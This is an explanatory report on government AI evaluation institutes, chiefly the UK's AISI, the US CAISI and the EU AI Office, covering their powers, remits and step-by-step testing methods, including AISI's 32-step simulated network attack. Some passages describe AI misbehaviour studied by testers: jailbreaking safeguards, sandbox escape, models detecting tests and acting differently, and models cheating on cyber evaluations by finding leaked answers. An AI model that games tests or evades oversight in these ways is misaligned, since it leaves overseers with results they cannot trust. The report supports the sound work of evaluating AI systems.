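# Government AI evaluation institutes: what they do, who works in them, and how they work with independent evaluators

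## What is a government AI evaluation institute?

A government AI evaluation institute is a public body that mainly tests advanced AI models, or develops methods for testing them, and reports the results to ministers and officials. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US institute is a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It has had three official names in three years, and this report uses CAISI, its abbreviation from 2025, for all of them. By October 2024, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France had also founded, designated or announced comparable bodies.

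These institutes concentrate on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments defined the frontier similarly in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Because the most advanced models keep changing, an institute's work on them has no end point. A test that was difficult for the best models of 2023 may be trivial for those of 2026.

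An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It can be a simple set of exam questions with a marking scheme or an elaborate simulation of a company network that the model tries to break into. The model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, which is the testers' effort to get its best performance through methods such as better prompts, software tools, more computing time, or extra training on similar tasks (fine-tuning). A model might fail a hacking task when given one attempt and a bare instruction, but pass when given tools and a hundred attempts. Unless readers know how hard the testers tried, they can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up early.

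### Three kinds of test

Some tests measure what a model can do. An institute might give the model a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure, and check whether it succeeds. One of the research questions on the AI Security Institute's website is how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks.

Others measure how well a model's *safeguards* hold, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. They resemble an inspector's test of a shop, in which a sixteen-year-old is sent in to buy beer. The inspector knows the shop stocks beer and wants to find out whether the cashier will sell it. Similarly, AI testers try to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting round its refusals with disguised or manipulative requests.

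Testers also give a model an ordinary task and look for behaviour that nobody requested, such as deceiving the user or exceeding its permissions. AISI places such questions under "alignment", the study of how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend.

A reassuring result on one of these tests is no evidence about the others. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them, so testers who want to measure its knowledge prefer a version without the safeguards. The remedies also differ, since a developer can repair a weak filter, but a dangerous ability may require limits on who can use the model.

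### Why governments wanted testers of their own

Testing of this kind barely existed before governments took it up. Araujo and colleagues write that the field began in late 2022 and early 2023, inside AI companies and a few nonprofit research groups, and they judge that the outside groups could not have kept up with the industry alone. That left developers as the main judges of their own products. A company with a finished model and a launch date has good reason to stop looking for problems once the results seem acceptable, even if its staff are honest. Outsiders who read the company's account of its tests cannot tell how thorough they were without running their own.

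Another reason for governments to do this testing is that some of it requires classified knowledge, which companies and charities mostly don't have. To judge whether a model's answer would bring somebody closer to a working biological or chemical weapon, a tester has to know what a correct answer looks like. Araujo and colleagues write only that the institutes "may" have benefited from other agencies' sensitive information. The link has since become more explicit. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence.

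The US government's AI evaluation centre has a fairly limited role. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads "unclassified" evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinates with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. The most secret knowledge presumably stays with those partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government's current capacity falls well short of the threat, and proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities.

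Ministers also need evidence that they can act on. When they decide whether to legislate, or whether to warn banks and hospitals about a new kind of cyber attack, they should not have to depend on the seller's description of the product. Even a government that wants few rules wants to know what the models can do. The White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, a presidential order of June 2026, opens by attacking "overly burdensome regulation", then states that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" which agencies must handle together.

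### From a taskforce to a network, and three changes of name

The UK acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The US announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024.

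At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union agreed to form an international network of institutes. They wanted "complementarity and interoperability" between their technical work, meaning that institutes should divide the labour sensibly and be able to use one another's results.

The names began to change on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to risks such as weapons development, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.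 Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are compatible with the announcement, which set limits on the institute's existing work. The additions were a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence and intelligence bodies.

The change of tone was sharper in Washington. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its full title.

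The latest American renaming is part of a wider change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their websites, reports and letters. The order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). For now, "Super Intelligence" covers the same technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt.

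This can easily mislead readers, because "superintelligence" in a US government document from late 2026 may mean ordinary software such as a spam filter, while in most writing about AI it means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

CAISI's official name has changed accordingly, and NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order does not require agencies to rewrite earlier documents, so those keep the earlier names. For example, the same NIST page still carries a "CAISI" assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026.

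### Institutes, regulators, independent evaluators and auditors

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, so a developer that ignores it risks legal consequences. It resembles an institute in that it has an AI safety unit, treats model evaluation as a core activity and represents the EU in the international network. But Araujo and colleagues set it apart because in 2024 it was the only body of this type whose work fed directly into regulation. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no power to enforce rules. When their staff found a serious problem, they could tell the developer, inform ministers and perhaps publish, but others decided what to do about it.

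An independent evaluator is a nonprofit, academic group or firm that tests models and belongs neither to the developer nor to a government. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, two of the research organisations that helped to start the field. Their tests can look identical to an institute's, but a government body has a claim to other agencies' secret information and to a company's attention that a nonprofit lacks. Araujo and colleagues suspect that companies give institutes access to their models partly because they expect stronger enforcement if they refuse.

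An auditor checks whether a company has kept a promise or met a standard. Financial auditors, for example, examine whether a company's accounts follow the rules, not whether its business plan is wise. AI audits became a higher political priority on the same day as Executive Order 14434, when the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies committed to internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards, according to the CBS News report *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An auditor may test a model as part of this work, but only to check whether the company has kept its commitments, while an institute can also examine dangers that no company has promised to prevent.

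### An early description, from 2024

Araujo, Fort and Guest published their study in October 2024, less than a year after the Bletchley summit. They concentrated on the institutes in the UK, the US and Japan, which they called the "first wave", and excluded those in the EU, Singapore, Canada and France as too different or too new. All three first-wave institutes were part of government, had technical specialists at their core, and worked on the safety of advanced models rather than on AI policy as a whole. They were also small and fairly free of procedure, which the researchers considered an advantage in a field that changes faster than most policy areas.

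The study sorts the institutes' activities into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve evaluation. Their resources were very unequal. The UK had set aside £100 million for the period to 2030 and employed dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024/2025 and about a dozen staff. Japan's budget was unclear.

This common model was based more on plans than on practice. According to the paper itself, only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US had detailed intentions, and Japan had announced that its institute would not carry out research and development at all. The paper's account of the three institutes therefore largely describes the UK's AISI. Its emphasis on "safety" is also out of date, because within eight months of publication the British and American governments had both removed the word from their institutes'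 names.

The study's account of the institutes' weaknesses is less dated. Critics complained that the institutes had specialised too narrowly, but for opposing reasons. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of technology, argued that developers can game benchmarks and simulated attacks, that such tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in actual use. Interest groups in the US worried that attention to safety would slow the industry down in its competition with China. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish their priorities and explain them. The British government responded in 2025 by excluding bias from its institute's work entirely, which made its position clear but did not meet the Ada Lovelace researchers' objection.

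Another complaint was that the institutes duplicate the work of international bodies, which already write technical standards. China and many developing countries would also rather see cooperation run through the United Nations than through a club of rich states. The institutes might also duplicate one another if each new one runs the same general tests. One option in the study is a division of labour in which countries with a place in the chip supply chain, such as Japan and the Netherlands, would work on the governance of computing power, while the UK and Canada would draw on their researchers. According to the study, some overlap is still useful because a second team may catch what the first missed.

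The most serious weakness is dependence on AI companies. An institute without legal powers needs developers to grant it early access to their models, so its officials may hesitate to criticise them. Critics also feared that voluntary cooperation would reduce support for binding law. Araujo and colleagues recommended openness, and advised governments to leave regulation to other agencies so that the institutes could stay technical. That advice protects the institutes' working relationship with companies but does not reduce their dependence on them. Araujo and colleagues also acknowledged that an agency that both tests and regulates could write rules that fit the technology better.

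## What is each institute asked to do?

A government may ask its institute to do any of seven jobs: test models, research better tests and safeguards, advise ministers, write guidance and standards, help other agencies with AI, work with institutes abroad, and enforce the law. No institute does all seven in full. AISI mostly tests models and does research. CAISI also tests models, but it writes guidance and helps other federal agencies too. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office can punish companies.

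Evaluating AI can involve very different kinds of work. One evaluator might spend months working with security-cleared chemists to find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Another might help a government office choose a chatbot by checking whether it summarises benefits claims correctly. An institute that takes on both jobs has to divide its staff between them.

### AISI: a research body inside a ministry

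The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release, reports its findings to British ministers and allied governments, and researches ways to make AI systems safer. It funds outsiders to do part of this safety research, through more than £15 million in grants. AISI also releases some of its software for free, including Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, so other testers can build on its work.

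AISI's research covers much more than the word "security" suggests. It studies control, meaning how people could oversee an AI system whose aims differ somewhat from theirs. It also studies autonomy, such as whether a system could do AI research by itself, copy itself to other computers or evade attempts to stop it. Other research looks at how AI could influence people's views and how society could cope as important industries come to rely on it.

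Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed the institute in February 2025, also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). AISI can test open models without the developer's permission because anybody can download them. Kyle said the government would share the test results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

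AISI can neither approve nor ban a model, and Kyle promised companies that its testing was not a "barrier to market access". If AISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer could still release it. AISI relies on persuasion instead, and says that working closely with companies lets it support their decisions about safety.

Ministers created AISI without an act of Parliament, and they changed its name and remit with a speech and a press release. The institute is therefore easy to adapt when the technology changes, but a future minister could just as easily narrow its work or close it.

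### CAISI: industry's contact point in Washington

CAISI has more tasks, and they have changed more often. It is the US government's main point of contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems or research them with officials. NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also helps companies develop voluntary standards, compares American AI systems with those of adversaries, and tracks how widely people adopt foreign systems. It searches adversaries' systems for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger.

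CAISI must also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. This diplomatic role is in tension with its evaluation work, because officials who are supposed to measure American and Chinese models impartially are also supposed to advance American interests. AISI's account of its own work includes no similar task.

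Several of these tasks come from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Under the plan, CAISI was to work with developers to examine their frontier models for national security risks. It was also to work with industry so that teams responding to cyber incidents have standards and equipment that take account of AI, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a more political task, which was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The plan also gave CAISI work on security standards for data centres, guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, and regular meetings where the agencies could share what they had learned.

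CAISI has acted on much of this. It has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including V4 Pro in April 2026. According to NIST, it has also advised evaluators to state the statistical assumptions behind their scores and, more recently, set out how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

None of this gives CAISI power over companies. As Steptoe notes, it cannot issue regulations, although its findings could prompt another agency to do so. Its position within government is also insecure.

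The June 2026 presidential order on AI and security shows how easily other agencies can take over part of CAISI's work. It made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order never mentions CAISI. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

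CAISI has a role in the voluntary testing framework that followed. The size of that role is hard to judge because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Control over CAISI may be shifting too. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information from 12 October 2026, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would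 bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI, but would also make it harder for them to publish a finding the White House disliked.

A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. TechRadar reports in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the group's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards. That remit overlaps with CAISI's.

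### CAISI's work for other agencies, and NIST's separate platform

CAISI brings together specialists from across government in the TRAINS Taskforce. Its members can take part in evaluations and regularly comment on them, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI also helps agencies buy AI. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help design tests of how well models perform in real office work and how secure they are. The two bodies also plan to develop methods for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

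This could give the government some leverage, though it is a long way from testing whether a model can help to build a weapon. GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would let officials test suppliers' AI systems for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. A company that signed such a contract would have to accept evaluation, which CAISI has no legal power to demand. The government would have this leverage only over companies that want federal business, and it could make testing political. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* could not establish whether the evaluations under the CAISI agreement would look for the "ideological biases" that President Trump has attacked, or whether GSA would publish them.

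NIST also evaluates AI outside CAISI. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing platform open to anyone who accepts its rules. A common problem with AI tests is that a high score may only show that the model memorised answers from its training data. To avoid this, NIST keeps AITE's data away from developers (NIST, 2026). Organisations with an unpublished dataset can submit it with a task and learn how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with others.

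The first three tasks all ask a model to interpret images:

- In the quantum science task, a model helps to control tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons. It has 641 trials, and NIST scores the size of the model's errors.
- The genomics task has 10,000 trials on differences between human genomes, scored by average error rate.
- The public safety task has 3,000 trials in which a model must recognise emergencies. Its score takes account of both missed events and false alarms.

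These tests measure usefulness rather than danger. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* mentions that the White House wants NIST to concentrate on standards and measurement, and the tests fit that aim. AITE is far more open than AISI's work on foreign models. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency will post the result of every system a developer submits, along with the developer's name. Participation is voluntary, however, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score can stay away.

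### The EU AI Office: a regulator that evaluates

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on behalf of the European Commission, which has sole authority under the Act to enforce them. Developers that sell these models in the EU must document how the models work, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

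Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An EU evaluation can therefore have a different purpose from one at AISI. AISI researchers want to know what a model can do, but EU officials may also have to show that a developer broke the law, with evidence that would survive a challenge in the EU's courts. That favours careful records and established methods, even when a newer test would reveal more.

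Besides enforcing the Act, the Office organised the writing of a code of practice, published in July 2025, which gives developers one way to show that they comply. It also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe, so, like CAISI, it has to supervise an industry that it is supposed to help.

### Eight smaller bodies

Eight other countries have founded or announced comparable bodies, none of which can itself compel a developer to hand over a model. Most of their governments built on existing organisations. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre. France brought together several state bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and its national measurement laboratory, and put the prime minister's defence and security secretariat in charge. Canada divides the research between its National Research Council and CIFAR, a charity that funds academics.

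Japan's institute is part of a state agency for information technology and has published guides on evaluating and attacking AI systems. South Korea's is in a public research laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, so the Korean body has a firmer legal basis than AISI. India's institute is a central hub with a network of universities, and India's wider programme includes the work on bias that Britain excluded from AISI's remit. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and wants it to test models and advise on gaps in existing law.

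China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that takes part in talks with foreign institutes. A separate regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires security assessments of many public chatbots before they launch.

| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Main tasks | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
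| UK: AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision | Testing, research, advice | None |
| US: CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce Department decision | Testing, guidance, voluntary standards, help to agencies | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Enforcement, evaluation, guidance | Information, model evaluations, withdrawal, fines |
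| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Guidance, coordination between ministries | None |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Research on testing | None |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | Testing, research | None of its own |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Research | None |
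| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat | Government decision | Coordination of evaluation and research | None |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Government decision | Research through universities | None |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Testing, advice on gaps in law | None |
| China | Network of existing organisations | Voluntary association | Research, international exchange | None |

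### What each design gains and loses

A research body can move quickly. AISI describes itself as a startup in government, and because it has no rules to enforce, it can drop a test as soon as the test becomes too easy. It can also recruit people who would never apply to a regulator. But it depends on others to act on what it finds.

A method that NIST settles on can spread widely without a law, partly through its AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. The consortium has grown from about 200 members to about 280, but its size is a poor guide to its influence. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, and that it has been unclear what the group does. Voluntary standards also need the agreement of the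 companies expected to follow them, which tends to make the standards slow to develop and mild.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AISI with a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this test, an overseer must be able to see what somebody is doing, make them justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is inadequate. The FDA can do all three for medical devices, since it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. AISI can see a good deal and ask questions, but it lacks the regulator's power to impose consequences.

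Even a regulator with legal power can misjudge an AI model. Rost points out that FDA reviewers can still judge most of the devices they approve, while recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A regulator that misreads such a test may fine the wrong company or clear a dangerous model. The study's ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost says that six cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because the AI is more capable or because the institutions are badly designed.

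A regulator may also hear less from companies. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model's safeguards failed last week. Telling AISI might bring free help from specialists, while telling the AI Office might start an investigation, so the company's lawyers will want to review the message first. This is an argument from incentives, and the threat of regulation may also give companies a reason to talk to institutes. If Araujo and colleagues are right that companies cooperate with institutes partly to avoid stronger enforcement, an institute without enforcement powers gets candour only as long as companies believe a stricter body could replace it. AISI may therefore have some of its access because regulators like the AI Office exist.

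### The dispute over security

In 2025, Kyle excluded bias from AISI's work. That ruled out studying, for example, whether a model that sorts job applications marks women down, or whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. The institute still works on loss of human control and on AI's influence over people's opinions, so its remit is broader than crime and national defence.

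Kyle defended the limit by saying that AISI's staff are scientists and "not politicians". What counts as unfair treatment is partly a moral and legal question, and an unelected research team has no special authority to answer it. He also thought the remaining risks were urgent enough on their own. Every model that AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, and in 2024 models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time.

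The limit also makes practical sense. AISI has access to secret information and unreleased models, which few others have. It should use that access to study weapons and cyber attacks, because a university can study bias in a released model without a security clearance.

Kyle's argument about politicians is weaker than it looks. AISI's scientists measure how much help a model gives with a chemical weapon, and ministers decide how much is too much. The scientists could also measure how often a model makes mistakes about different groups, and leave Parliament and the courts to judge how much bias is acceptable.

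Rost describes an American case that supports both sides. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, which shows that outsiders can detect bias without a government institute. But when a defendant's challenge to COMPAS reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the court could not check how the program worked because its method was a trade secret. A public body with access to the developer might have been able to check. Outsiders would probably find it even harder to explain a bias in a frontier model, which is much more complex than COMPAS.

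The American renaming a few months later caused a similar argument. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role was "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy campaign group, welcomed the focus on security and asked lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority. FedScoop was right about the testing, which has continued, but Carvao's criticism fits CAISI's other duties better, especially the instruction to oppose foreign regulation.

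NIST still works on bias, although "safety" was dropped from the centre's name. One of the consortium's six task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative AI. Britain could have divided the work in a similar way, which would have made the narrowing of AISI easier to defend, but Kyle did not assign the excluded work to anyone in his speech. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office enforce the laws on discrimination and personal data, but neither is mainly a body for testing AI models.

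## How does an institute test a model, step by step?

An institute picks a specific way AI could cause harm, designs tasks to test whether a model makes that harm easier, and compares the model's results with those of people or older models. It then reports to the developer, to ministers and sometimes to the public. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the procedure in detail, though the institute offered it as a starting point for discussion rather than as firm recommendations.

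The simulated cyber attack "The Last Ones" shows how the steps of a test fit together. AISI built an imitation of a company's computer network to test whether an AI model could carry out a long attack by itself. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

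### Choosing the threat and the tasks

Testers first need a *risk model*, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where an AI model could help them, because a question like "Could AI help criminals?" is too broad to test. For example, in "The Last Ones", the attacker already has access to a company's network and wants to take over all of it.

Testers also use the risk model to decide smaller matters, such as how to word the prompts. If the risk comes from amateurs, the prompts should read like an amateur's, and AISI suggests copying them from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. An expert's precise question might draw out a dangerous answer that an amateur wouldn't get. Testers also need a range of tasks, because a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another, as AISI found.

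Some tasks, such as making a nerve agent, are too dangerous to give to volunteers in a test. Testers instead look for a harmless task that needs similar skills, and ask specialists whether it is similar enough.

CAISI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry, where the same procedure can often be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran the test on about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. The results also give information about the models' safeguards, because models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use.

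AISI has four main ways of testing a model:

- Automated questions, which software can ask in large numbers and mark without human help.
- Agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps using software tools. "The Last Ones" is one of these.
- Expert red teaming, in which specialists question the model at length to find dangerous abilities or gaps in its safeguards.
- Human studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

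Human studies come closest to measuring what ministers want to know, but they are slow and expensive. In 2024, AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results showed a worrying jump, staff would spend another week or two testing by hand. Only the most serious findings would justify a human study or several weeks of work by outside specialists.

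This saves time, but if a quick test misses a danger, the institute never runs the slower one. AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how far it could rely on the quick tests.

### Comparing the model with people

A score of 60% on a chemistry test could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well people do on the same questions. Testers therefore compare the model's score with those of experts, novices or earlier models.

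AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack in "The Last Ones". The estimate gives a sense of the difficulty, but it is weaker evidence than a timed trial with security professionals would be.

Even a proper trial can mislead, because the result depends on the conditions set for the human participants. A chemist with ten minutes and no reference books will do worse than one with an afternoon and a search engine, so the model will look more impressive compared with the first chemist. AISI lists several such design choices, including whether participants can use the internet, how long they have, and whether they have any reason to try hard.

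### Getting the model's best performance

Testers then work on elicitation, which can include adjusting the model's settings and bypassing its safeguards. A hacking agent also needs software that lets it run commands on a computer and read the output.

They also decide how much computing to use. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, often a short word or part of a longer one. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the network attack. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so AISI expected it would have done better with a higher one.

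Too small a token budget can hide the difference between an old model and a new one. In AISI's later chart of the same test, which The Decoder reproduces in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the older GPT-4o levels off early, while the newest models climb steeply beyond one million tokens. A tester who stopped at one million tokens would have missed much of the newest models' advantage.

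Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers search for the best prompts using the same tasks as the final test, the score may overstate how well the model would do on new tasks. AISI therefore uses separate sets of tasks for elicitation and for the final test.

### Preparing and running the test

AISI plans the experiment before it receives the model. Staff write down the risk model, the tasks, the comparison group, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim they expect to make, and they draft the report. They leave the final prompts open because they need to adapt them to the model. Scientists call this kind of planning preregistration. It saves time when a launch is only weeks away, and it should make it harder for testers to pick the most striking analysis after seeing the results.

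An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a method for removing its safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked. So AISI gives staff only the information they need, and uses code names for each company and each round of testing.

The model works inside a *sandbox*, a closed computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. AISI also tests how secure sandboxes are. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether AI agents can break out of one.

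Testers repeat each task because the same model can approach it differently each time, so one attempt may fail after an early mistake while the next succeeds. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at "The Last Ones" in April.

### Marking the results

Some hacking tasks are easy to mark. Testers hide a piece of text, called a flag, in a computer system that the model has to break into, and software checks whether the model has found it. AISI uses many of these short puzzles alongside its long simulated attacks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

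Tests of long attacks need partial credit, because otherwise a model that failed at step 31 would score the same as one that failed at step 1. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it got past the difficult part and finished. Those three account for 96 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven attempts, or roughly 18 each. That is only a little further than Opus 4.6 usually got, so the average makes the difference between the models look more uniform than it was.

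Written answers are harder to mark. AISI has another AI model mark them using a scheme written by specialists, and adjusts the process by comparing the model's marks with those of human experts. The model can still be biased, for instance towards longer answers. In 2025 AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable AI markers are.

A model can also get the right answer by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might find an answer that a tester left in a file by mistake, and software that checks only the answer would credit it with a skill it didn't use. Testers therefore also have to read the record of what the model did, which can be very long. AISI has released software to help.

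### What ten attempts can show

In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, according to AISI results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten.

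Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled in a month, from 30% to 60%. A model that succeeds three times in ten might have an underlying success rate well above or below 30%, just as a fair coin can land on heads three times in ten.

A confidence interval shows how wide the range is. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

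Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in ten, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

| Model version | Simulated attack | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
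| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two versions on "The Last Ones" overlap a great deal. If the versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, chance alone would divide those nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests this, but the change from three to six is weak evidence by itself.

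Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do the task at all, because one complete attack proves it. For some threats, this matters more than the exact success rate. If the true rate were only 11%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

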